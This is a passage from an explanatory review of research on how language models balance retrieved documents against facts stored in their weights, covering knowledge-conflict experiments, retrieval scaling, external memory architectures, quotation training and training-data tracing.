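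Real networks only approximate the formula, but it suggests that a convincing passage influences the output more, and that any passage influences it less when the model already gives one answer a high probability. It also means that a model can follow a passage and still be faithful to its training data in one sense, because in ordinary writing an answer usually agrees with the text just before it.

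### Measuring which source wins

In the standard experiment, researchers establish which answer a model gives to a question, show it a passage that supports a different answer, and record which of the two it then gives. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made the contrary passages by swapping names. In a text about the First World War, for example, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", so the passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917. A model asked whom the US fought might still answer "Germany". The researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage.

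Their measure, the memorisation ratio, is

original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer to 30 questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 20, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%. The ratio ignores the other 20 answers, although many are new errors that the conflict caused. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a very low ratio may only mean that the model never knew the original answer.

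Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models to answer questions from a retrieved passage, then tested them on passages in which the original answer had been replaced with a different one. Among responses that matched either answer, they measured the share that gave the original. In one set of results, this ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning data, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that data, and only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. When the models didn't follow the passage, they were therefore mostly repeating answers from fine-tuning. The ratio also grew with model size, rising on the familiar answers from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion.

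Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, summarises this work as showing that models ignored the document about 47% of the time. But the result depended heavily on the questions, the model and the passages used in fine-tuning. When these passages often lacked the answer, the models relied more on memory, presumably because they had learned that passages were unreliable. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found very little memorisation in a system trained with many passages per question, with a memorisation ratio below 3.6% on one dataset and below 8.5% on another.

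### Fluent contrary passages

Swapping one name in a passage can make it contradict itself. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which was reasonable given the contradiction.

The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write contrary passages from scratch. They first asked each model a question without documents and had it explain its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a coherent passage supporting a different answer. For example, if the model had named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the passage might describe Jeff Dean in that role. An automated check confirmed that each passage supported the new answer. The researchers also discarded questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own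 explanation, since its original answer was evidently unstable.

On PopQA, ChatGPT kept its original answer in only 3.7% of cases when it saw two passages contradicting that answer and nothing else. This is the source of the often-quoted figure that it follows the text 96% of the time. GPT-4 kept its answer in 8.9% of cases and PaLM 2 in 15.8%. On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, one small model, Vicuna-7B, kept its answer in 44.9% of cases.

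The same models followed the passage much less often when Xie and colleagues used swapped names instead, so the quality of the passage explains at least part of the difference from the 2021 results. It probably also mattered that Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on the question set, whereas Xie and colleagues tested general-purpose models and gave them a multiple-choice question.

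Models changed their answers less often when the prompt also contained a passage supporting the original answer. With one passage for each answer, ChatGPT kept its original answer in 43.0% of cases and GPT-4 in 65.4%. GPT-4's rate was about 80% for the most popular subjects. Even when two of the three passages contradicted its answer, GPT-4 kept it about half the time. The order of the passages also affected some models. Llama 2 7B kept its answer in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. A search engine's ranking could therefore determine which answer such a model gives, even if the retrieved pages are the same.

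### The Three Regimes account

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies seemed to disagree because they tested three different situations. When a model is given only a contrary document, the document's quality should matter most. When the model's own answer is also a candidate, the result should depend on how well the model learned the fact. When the instructions specify which source to use, they should matter more than either factor.

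To test these predictions, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 PopQA questions, grouped by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each contrary document was a single, confidently worded sentence that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In one condition, the model saw only this sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. A third test used 100 of the questions, with an instruction that the model use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The figures measure how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

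| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subjects | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
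| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The predictions mostly held. When the models saw only the sentence, the subject's fame made little difference to four of them but did affect Llama, partly because some of the wrong answers were absurd. One sentence named an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. After committing to an answer, all the models except Gemini followed the sentence much less often when its subject was famous. Instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all the models followed it nearly every time.

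The second condition changed two things, because its prompt also stated that the sources disagreed. The position of the earlier answer mattered too. GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 98.2% of the time when the user reminded it of its earlier answer, compared with 84.0% when that earlier answer appeared in the model's own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly found that confidence was higher when an answer appeared to be the model's own.

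Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the documents, so the first prediction rests mainly on the comparison by Xie and colleagues. Changing an answer was not always a loss, because the models had answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document. In the version with a reminder, Llama adopted the contrary answer more often when its first answer had been wrong (83.0% of cases) than when it had been right (56.6%). The difference was much smaller for the other models.

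### Questions meant to be answered from memory

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested models on several kinds of task using the same underlying facts. They took questions with two or more acceptable answers, each supported by a real passage, and identified the answer that a model consistently endorsed. In the memory task, they gave the model a passage but told it to ignore the passage and answer from its own beliefs. The model then gave an explanation and chose from four options.

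GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it. This fell to 71.8% when the passage supported a different answer implausibly, and to 33.7% when it did so plausibly. The 89.2% baseline does not measure unaided recall, because those prompts included a supporting passage.

In this task, an answer is correct if it matches the one the model endorsed earlier. The questions come from real disagreements between sources, so the alternative may be equally true. The fall to 33.7% therefore shows that GPT-5.2 often abandoned its own belief, but not that it became less truthful by the same amount.

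The result also seems to conflict with the table above, where GPT-5.5 adopted the document's answer only 6.1% of the time after a similar instruction. However, the two studies used different models and materials. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences with wrong answers and warned of possible errors, while Sun and colleagues used full passages supporting plausible answers. An instruction to rely on memory may protect a model much better from a bare false assertion than from a well-supported alternative.

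Models also sometimes failed to follow the passage when told to. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage that contradicted what it had learned than with one that agreed. Conflict made little difference only when the task was to copy a sentence.

When Sun and colleagues made the passage more persuasive by adding an explanation of why the contrary answer was right, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 57.4% on questions about the passage but fell from 48.5% to 28.1% on questions meant to be answered from memory. Repeating the original passage also improved accuracy on questions about it, and interfered less with answers from memory.

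Conflicts can also affect the grading of such experiments, so a model that faithfully reports a false document may score worse than it should. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether answers matched a reference, and told it to ignore outside knowledge. In one case, the reference answer was that people can treat a toothache at home. The response agreed, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

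### How the network combines the two sources

Each layer of a language model adds to a running representation of the text. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so they can copy an answer from a passage. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and researchers regard them as the main store of facts. The score of each possible next token depends on the sum of these additions, so a head that copies the passage's answer competes directly with a feed-forward layer that supplies the stored one.

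In *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-examined three studies of how models handle such contradictions. They used prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", which a model can complete with either the stated word or the true one. GPT-2 gave the true word for only 412 of 10,000 prompts, although it could complete all of them correctly without the false statement.

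Earlier work had found a few attention heads that favour the true answer. When Campregher and colleagues multiplied two of these heads' attention to the false word by five, GPT-2 gave the true answer 5,032 times. Multiplying it by ten raised the count to 5,274, but multiplying by 100 disrupted the model so much that the count fell to 70. Changing random heads in the same layer had no comparable benefit.

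These heads evidently suppress the copying of words in general, true or false, rather than detecting falsehoods or recalling facts. When Campregher and colleagues put the true statement in the prompt instead of a false one, strengthening the heads made the model less accurate. With the attention multiplied by ten, both GPT-2 and the larger Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer less than 70% of the time.

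Some of the apparent recall was also copying, from the subject's name. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the name contained the correct answer, as "Toyota Corolla" contains "Toyota". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these cases but only 23% of the others. Pythia depended less on such hints. In prompts without them, strengthening the heads raised its share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. This is better evidence that weakening copying can help a model answer from stored knowledge.

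The effects also varied by subject. Some heads in Pythia favoured the true answer for one type of question and the false one for another, and one influential head mainly encoded words for places and languages. Attention heads therefore do more than copy, and their role is only roughly separate from that of the feed-forward layers. An adjustment that works for geography might worsen answers on other subjects. The experiments used small, old models and single-token answers, so they provide little evidence about how a current model weighs several long documents.

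### Training a model to follow the text or choose between sources

Whether a model should follow retrieved text depends on how reliable the text and the model's memory are. Suppose retrieved pages are right 90% of the time, the model's unaided answers about obscure subjects are right 40% of the time, and the pages' errors are independent of the model's. When the two conflict and exactly one is right, it is the page in 93% of cases (0.54 out of 0.58). If the model's answers about famous subjects are right 99% of the time, its memory is right in 92% of such conflicts (0.099 out of 0.108). A model that always follows the page would make avoidable errors on the subjects it answers most reliably from memory.

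Longpre and colleagues trained a model to simply follow the supplied passage by adding passages with swapped names to the fine-tuning data. On questions from that data, the memorisation ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. With unaltered passages, accuracy on new questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, but accuracy on the fine-tuning questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, probably because the model stopped using some answers it had memorised. The researchers always supplied a passage, so the results do not show whether the model could still recall those answers without one.

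Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, adjust the balance without changing the original weights. They add a small control to each feed-forward layer, which multiplies the layer's output by

α = 2σ(w · h + b)

where h is the current representation, σ again takes values between 0 and 1, and w and b are the only parts that training changes. Each layer's contribution can therefore vary between nothing and twice its normal strength, depending on the text. Training starts with α at 1, which reproduces the original model, and uses reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the reference answer and following the required format.

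Across six question sets with documents, SPARK raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights from 56.0 to 67.0, measured by word overlap between its answers and the reference answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 65.5. The 8-billion-weight model improved much less, from 75.1 to 75.9. Better use of sources was not the only reason for these gains. On three of the sets, the smaller model's average rose from 59.9 to 65.2 when training rewarded only the format, and to 69.1 with the full reward, so more than half of the improvement came without any reward for correct answers.

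Li and colleagues also tested the smaller model on MMLU, which involves no retrieved documents. The model's accuracy fell by 1.2 points with SPARK and by 5.1 points after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. This suggests that training a model to use documents can make it perform worse without them, and that SPARK avoids most of the loss. However, MMLU is multiple-choice, so it may not detect all of the loss. Developers can reverse any loss under SPARK by setting every α back to 1, which restores the original model.

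Other training tries to teach the model which source to trust. *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE, which builds training data from debates. The model to be trained proposes answers to a question that comes with a retrieved passage, a stronger model criticises them, and a third model decides when to stop. The researchers then compare the answers with the known correct one. Training makes correct answers more probable and misleading ones less probable, with separate weights for questions where the model's memory is right, the passage is right, or both are. After training, the model answers without a debate.

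The table shows the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that exactly matched the reference. The first two rows cover single-step questions, and the last covers medical questions.

| Retrieved text | Original model, without the text | Original model, with the text | After TRACE, with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31.7% | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Wrong | 32.3% | 11.3% | 37.5% |
| Self-contradictory | 29.7% | 59.5% | 90.6% |
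| Irrelevant | 64.5% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

When given a wrong passage, the original model lost about two thirds of its correct answers. After TRACE, the model did better with a wrong passage than the original did with none. It also made better use of correct passages, so it did not become more robust simply by ignoring documents. Its advantage was less consistent when useful and distracting passages appeared together. On HotpotQA, for instance, it scored 29.3%, while an earlier reinforcement learning method scored 31.5%.

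Some of TRACE's gain over the original model when given wrong passages may come from better-formed answers rather than improved recall, because an exact match requires the complete answer. Huang and colleagues found that training models to choose between sources often made them stop early, for example at "Consor" instead of "Consort of the United Kingdom". They added a penalty for stopping early, and without it the average score on six tests fell from 65.5% to 61.4%. The experiments did not include a test of the trained model without documents, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

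None of this work tracks individual facts before and after training, so the best estimate of how much unaided recall declines is the drop in MMLU score, which was small for SPARK and larger for ordinary fine-tuning. The loss probably depends on how many weights the training can change and whether the training examples include cases where the model's memory is right.

### When the retrieved text does not contain the answer

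A passage can also interfere with recall without contradicting anything. Xie and colleagues gave models irrelevant passages with questions the models had answered confidently without any passage. With one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT gave its original answer only 9.8% of the time. It chose an irrelevant answer in 18.2% of cases and "uncertain" in 72.0%. With three, it chose "uncertain" in 83.5% of cases. Llama 2 7B almost never chose "uncertain" and chose an irrelevant answer more than 92% of the time.

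ChatGPT often chose "uncertain" when no passage addressed the question. These abstentions are a misleading measure of what it knows, because it had stored an answer to every question. A failed search can therefore lower the content fidelity of a system's answers even though the weights have not changed. When Xie and colleagues added one passage supporting the original answer and one contradicting it, ChatGPT largely ignored the irrelevant text and chose "uncertain" in under 5% of cases.

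A model's confidence gives some warning of a conflict. Longpre and colleagues compared the probability that their model gave to its answer before and after they swapped the names in a passage. The probability fell in 74% of cases on familiar questions and in 64% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. A drop was most common when the model gave neither the original nor the substitute answer, occurring in 77–87% of cases. When the model kept the original answer, its confidence dropped in only 62–76%. A system that abstained at low confidence would catch some of the errors but miss many.

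More recent models differ greatly in how often they hedge. In the experiment by Jeripity Venkata, each model committed to an answer and then saw a sentence that contradicted it. DeepSeek V3 then gave neither its own answer nor the contrary one in 25.5% of cases, compared with 0.7% to 5.9% for the other four models. DeepSeek hedged about as often on famous subjects as on obscure ones, which suggests that its hedging did not depend much on how well it knew the fact.

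The TruthRL experiments with retrieved documents showed that training can make models abstain more often, but TRACE does not train for this. Huang and colleagues removed every question for which neither the model's memory nor the passage supported the correct answer, so training includes no cases where both sources fail and the model should say so.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether models would report a disagreement between sources. They gave the models two passages that supported different answers and asked for a response that reflected both. With plausible passages, four open models selected exactly the two correct options in 0.2% to 1.3% of cases. The published figures for GPT-5.2 include only its F1 score, 59.7%. A model that always chose only one of the two correct options would have an F1 of about 67%, so GPT-5.2 probably left out an answer in many cases too. Given one page that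 dates the festival to 1901 and another that dates it to 1910, such a system would tend to choose one year, and its user would not learn that the sources disagree.

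## Does retrieval improve access to the training data or replace it?

A retrieved page may come from the model's own pretraining data, in which case retrieval helps the model state something it was trained on but could not recall. Retrieval can also supply documents that the training data lacked. A more radical option is to design pretraining around an external memory, so that the model can look facts up instead of storing them all in its weights. The model can then use those facts only while the memory is attached.

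### New documents and familiar ones

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of retrieval comes from new information. They trained models with the open OLMo-2 design and 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model a datastore, a searchable collection of up to 20 billion tokens. Some datastores contained pages withheld from training, and others contained pages from the model's own training data. For each question, the system placed the five most relevant passages in the prompt.

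Their main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer, which is the exponential of the model's average loss on it, so lower is better. Suppose a model's perplexity is 5.0 without retrieval, 4.2 with familiar pages and 4.0 with held-out pages. Singh and colleagues call the drop of 0.8 the access benefit, because the model had already trained on the familiar pages. The further drop of 0.2 is the novelty premium, so familiar pages provide 80% of the total gain.

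In models with at least 728 million weights, retrieving pages from the training data provided 72–92% of the gain from retrieving held-out pages. The extra gain from held-out pages was largest in models with little pretraining for their size, and generally approached zero as pretraining increased. However, the held-out pages came from the same web crawl as the training pages, so the models had probably seen many of the same facts in other words. The extra gain would presumably be much larger for last week's news or a company's private files.

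A large access benefit may mean that the model had stored the facts but failed to recall them. It may also mean that the model never stored them, or that the passage helped by bringing up relevant vocabulary. The test that Calderon and colleagues used to separate encoding from recall could help distinguish these cases.

### A formula for the benefit

Singh and colleagues fitted a formula in which perplexity with retrieval equals perplexity without it, minus a gain:

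gain = C × (model size)^−δ × (pretraining tokens per weight)^−ζ × log(1 + η × datastore size)

They estimated the constants separately for each of nine benchmarks. A positive δ means that smaller models gain more, and a positive ζ means that models with less pretraining for their size gain more. Both were positive on seven benchmarks. When the researchers left some combinations of model and pretraining out of the fit, the formula predicted those results with an average error of 6.3%. It was much less accurate for the smallest model when they left that size out entirely.

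Because of the logarithm, enlarging the datastore soon stops helping much. A datastore with one token per model weight typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed. The constant η reached the highest value the researchers allowed on every benchmark, and at that value, doubling a datastore of a billion tokens increases the gain by only about 5%. Because η reached that limit, the experiment does not show how small a datastore could be before the benefit disappears.

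Retrieval could substitute for further pretraining once a model had seen about five tokens per weight, after which adding one token to the datastore lowered perplexity as much as pretraining on several more. This comparison counts tokens and leaves out most of the computation. Indexing the largest datastore took about half as much computation as pretraining the one-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens.

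### Why likelihood and accuracy disagree

Retrieval improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions more for larger models and those with more pretraining, the reverse of the pattern for perplexity. This held on all six benchmarks where the researchers could fit the formula to accuracy. On one set of school science questions, the fitted constants imply that doubling a model's pretraining shrinks its perplexity gain from retrieval by about 7% but increases its accuracy gain by about 39%.

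This is possible because perplexity depends only on the correct answer's probability, while accuracy depends on whether that probability is higher than the other answers'. For example, a passage might raise a small model's probability for the correct answer from 1% to 5%, and for the best wrong answer from 2% to 8%. The loss would fall by 1.61, but the model would still choose the wrong answer. In a large model, the passage might raise the correct answer from 30% to 36% and lower the best wrong one from 32% to 25%. The loss would fall by only 0.18, but the model would now choose correctly. Singh and colleagues found that the reversal appeared as soon as they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the wrong answers'.

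Accuracy is usually the more relevant measure of content fidelity, since users see the chosen answer. The gain in likelihood still matters if a system samples many answers, because a correct answer with a 5% probability will appear five times as often as one with a 1% probability.

### Searching the whole pretraining corpus

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on larger models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion weights. They pretrained the models on a mixture of web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and mathematics, then let them search the same datasets. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much more pretraining computation a model would need to reach the same MMLU score without retrieval.

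| Model size (billions of weights) | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Equivalent increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

The average multiplier was just under five. Fang and colleagues emphasise that it shrank at the largest scales, but their figures also imply that retrieval removed about 23% of the errors at every size. The largest model still benefited from searching its training data, although extra pretraining could match that benefit more easily than it could for smaller models.

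The smaller models had trained on only part of the datasets, so some of the pages they retrieved were new to them. When the researchers limited the 6.4-billion-weight model's retrieval to the exact text it had trained on, it scored 58.6%. This kept about 83% of the full gain and was within the range that Singh and colleagues found. About 14% of MMLU appeared somewhere in the datasets, but removing the documents that contained it made little difference, so copied test questions were not the main reason for the gain.

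The average multiplier from retrieval was 6.2 for science and mathematics and 2.5 for the humanities, although retrieval might be expected to help most with questions that require recall. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge may be harder to absorb in pretraining, or that the added text gives the model more material to process before it answers. If the second explanation is correct, part of the gain comes from better reasoning rather than better access to facts.

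Retrieval helped most on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of them correctly on its own and 74.0% when it could search the datasets. Llama's training data is undisclosed but probably overlaps substantially with those datasets.

The result depended on the method used to convert web pages to text. With Wikipedia alone as the datastore, the result was 59.1% with a widely used version from June 2025 and 69.0% with the researchers' own extraction from the same month. The existing versions often left out tables, bullet points and the summary boxes beside articles. A model trained on such a version may fail to state a fact from Wikipedia because the fact was never in its training data, rather than because of poor recall.

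Searching its own training data doesn't help every model. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) let three small base models search the web data they had trained on, and the models' scores on knowledge tests fell slightly. A model with 1.4 billion weights dropped from 46.9% to 46.1%, but scored 49.2% when it searched Wikipedia instead. The researchers attribute the drop to the quality of the web data. However, Fang and colleagues got good results from the same data with Llama 3.1 8B and a stronger search system, so weak search and the small models' difficulty in using long passages may explain more of the drop than data quality does.

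### Keeping facts out of the weights

Singh and colleagues trace the idea of building retrieval into pretraining to REALM (2020), which trained a language model and its search system together. RETRO (2022) used a large datastore to match the performance of models with more weights, and Atlas (2022) let developers update the documents without changing the generator. Systems like these mostly added external text and left the knowledge in the weights largely intact.

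More recent models are designed to keep certain facts out of their weights entirely. For *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the specific facts in 1,000 documents. They then trained a smaller model on these examples and used it to mark the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of about three billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries, each with an entity (such as Napoleon), a relation (date of birth) and a value (August 15th, 1769).

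During pretraining, the new model receives the value after each lookup, but the value's tokens do not count towards the loss. The model therefore learns to look up facts and use them, but is not trained to predict them. In a test on invented authors, the loss on the hidden facts stayed high throughout this kind of training, while ordinary training quickly reduced it. The high loss is good evidence that the weights had stored few of those facts.

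In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a fixed format. Their model's memory holds short pieces of text copied exactly from the training documents, and the model searches it with an internal vector instead of a written query. The table compares one such model, with 360 million weights, to an ordinary model trained on the same Wikipedia text. The last column shows the retrieval model's results with lookups turned off.

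| Test | Ordinary model | With memory | Memory switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (people, places and other entities) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing factual sentences) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Without its memory, the model lost most of its ability to answer short questions and did much worse than the ordinary model at completing factual sentences. Its biographies still had a higher FActScore than the ordinary model's, but FActScore measures only the share of claims that are correct, so the model may have made vaguer claims rather than known more. In the earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues, switching off the database reduced FActScore from 31.9 to 12.8, slightly below the ordinary model's 14.0. It also reduced the T-REx score from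 58.1 to 38.5, well below the ordinary model's 52.0.

With the memory attached, these small systems can state far more of their training data correctly. A version trained on more web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, about the same as GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. The small model had an advantage in this comparison because it could consult Wikipedia, which Fang and colleagues say contains over 70% of SimpleQA's answers. Most of its errors on PopQA came from looking up the wrong entry, and it rarely misused a correct one.

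Moving facts into a memory also affects distributional fidelity. In ordinary pretraining, the loss pushes the model towards the proportions in its data, such as the festival's seventy passages for 1901 and twenty for 1910, but here the year no longer contributes to the loss. The memory could contain an entry for every passage, but each lookup returns only the closest match, so the system might give the same year every time, depending on how the question resembles the stored passages.

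A database also lets developers remove a fact by deleting its entries. Both teams tested this with a benchmark in which a model must forget invented authors. After the deletion, the models' answers about those authors were statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never trained on them, and the models' other abilities did not suffer. Deletion deliberately reduces content fidelity, and it is much easier to control with a database than with fine-tuning.

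### Memories made of weights

An external memory can also consist of learned weights instead of text. Pouransari and colleagues sorted 3.2 billion documents into nested groups by topic and gave each group its own block of weights. The model loads the blocks that match a question, which adds about 10% to its size. The memory helped most with rare facts. For the chemical elements that appear least often in the data, a 1.4-billion-weight model gave the correct atomic number 17% of the time without the memory and 83% with it. Blocking the most relevant sixteenth of the memory reduced a smaller model's accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%.

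On broader knowledge tests, the 1.4-billion-weight model's score fell only from 54.9% to 51.3% when the researchers replaced the loaded blocks with a general-purpose block of the same size. It had scored 49.7% before they added the memory. The main network had already stored common facts during ordinary pretraining, a stage that Feldman and colleagues' models did not go through.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a table of learned vectors that a model looks up using the last few tokens it has read. With the table switched off, the model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual tests and 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. The model had never run without the table during training, so the disruption itself may account for some of the loss. *MLP Memory* (2025) instead trains a separate network to imitate a system that searches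 the entire pretraining set.

### Training a model to quote

All these systems are designed to get facts right, and most leave the wording to the model. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced Quote-Tuning, which trains a model to quote its pretraining data verbatim so that readers can check its output more easily. The model has no documents to copy from, so it must produce the quotations from its weights.

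The method uses the QUIP-Score, which is the share of all 25-character sequences in an answer that appear somewhere in a chosen corpus, in this case Wikipedia:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the model.
2. Calculate the QUIP-Score of each answer.
3. Pair an answer with a high score and one with a clearly lower score, keeping their lengths similar.
4. Train the model with DPO to prefer the answer that quotes more.

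Llama 2 7B Chat's average score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions people had typed into Google, and from 26.8% to 41.4% on questions from a Reddit forum that were not used in training. Instructing the original model to rely on Wikipedia had raised its score on the Google questions only to 36.2%. The answers stayed about the same length, and their similarity to reference answers changed little. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two points each.

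Zhang and colleagues also tested the Llama 2 base model on continuing Wikipedia articles. Quote-Tuning raised its score from 25.7% to 59.2%, while supervised fine-tuning on the actual continuations raised it to 29.1%. The model could evidently reproduce much more of Wikipedia's wording than it normally did, but training on more of the text did little to bring this out. Meta hasn't disclosed Llama 2's training data, but Wikipedia was very probably part of it.

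These experiments show that post-training can increase verbatim reproduction when it rewards quotation. They provide little evidence about the effect of ordinary chat training, because Zhang and colleagues tested the base and chat models on different tasks. The factuality rewards discussed earlier grade an answer's claims, not whether its wording has a source, so they could increase or decrease quotation.

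Zhang and colleagues did not combine their method with retrieval. A system with retrieved documents in its prompt can copy from them, and if those documents are also in the training data, each copied phrase reproduces training data. The model by Feldman and colleagues does this by design, because its lookups insert exact pieces of the training text. Singh and colleagues warn that retrieval from web data can make personal information and copyrighted text easier to reach.

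### Matching an answer to its sources

To measure textual fidelity, researchers need to search the training data for a model's wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this across trillions of tokens. It relies on a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the corpus, which makes it possible to find a phrase without reading the whole corpus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the procedure:

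1. Split the answer into tokens.
2. Starting from each word, find the longest run of tokens that appears exactly in the training data.
3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it does not break a word.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

One match in an answer about the singer Celine Dion was "Born on March 30, 1968, in". The tool can find matches only if the training data is open to search, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

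Exact matching misses text that a model has copied with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens but fell far behind a competing method on passages longer than 15 tokens. Each new name broke the match into shorter pieces found in many documents, so the true source no longer ranked first.

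A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the statement from that document. Many pages may contain the phrase, or the model may have produced it from general patterns. The documents that influenced an answer may also share none of its wording. *TRAK* (2023) studies the harder task of finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. It takes facts that a model can state only after fine-tuning on a set of abstracts, and tests whether a method can find the abstracts that express each fact.

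### Why an exact quotation can be false

A quoted answer is about as reliable as its source. Zhang and colleagues found that Quote-Tuning raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative from 46.6% to 51.5%, although its reward did not depend on whether the answers were true. They attribute this to Wikipedia's relative reliability, and note that the model also became somewhat more likely to decline to answer. The same procedure with a corpus of conspiracy theories would reward a model for repeating them. In the festival example, a model that quotes any of the seventy passages giving 1901 reproduces its source exactly but gives the wrong date.

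A quotation can also mislead when its source is accurate. An article might state that "the festival began in 1901, according to a story that historians now reject". A model that copies only the first five words turns a correct account into a false one. It could also join the start of one passage to the end of another, making a sentence that appears in no source even though each part was copied exactly. Even a statement quoted exactly can go out of date.

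Measures of quotation detect such errors poorly. Suppose a model copies a 100-character passage ending in "1910" but changes the year to "1901". The passage contains 76 overlapping sequences of 25 characters, and only the last two include a changed digit. If the other 74 are in the corpus, the false answer has a QUIP-Score of at least 97%. A model that gave the correct year in its own words could score close to zero.

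## Do these methods narrow the range of what a model says?

A system can state only true facts, or quote its sources exactly, and still give almost the same answer every time. If the festival model always answers 1910, each answer is correct, but a user who asks repeatedly will never learn that most accounts give another year. Post-training usually makes a model's answers less varied, but there is much less evidence about training aimed specifically at factual errors. Retrieval can make answers more varied.

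A model's answers can vary in wording, overall meaning, factual claims or opinions. "The festival began in 1901" and "1901 was the festival's first year" differ only in wording. A history of the festival's music and a history of its finances differ in overall meaning. Two histories that differ only in the founding year have almost the same overall meaning but make different factual claims. Answers can also express different opinions about whether the town should keep paying for the festival. A model may lose one kind of variety and keep another, so the results depend on which kind researchers measure.

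### Measuring variety

Mean embedding distance measures variety in meaning. A separate network converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction in space. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Researchers average this distance over every pair of answers to the same prompt. The measure can be insensitive to small factual differences, because two long answers that differ only in a date will have nearly identical embeddings.

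Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species, can be applied to separate claims. Researchers group claims that mean the same thing, calculate the share pᵢ of each group, and compute

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

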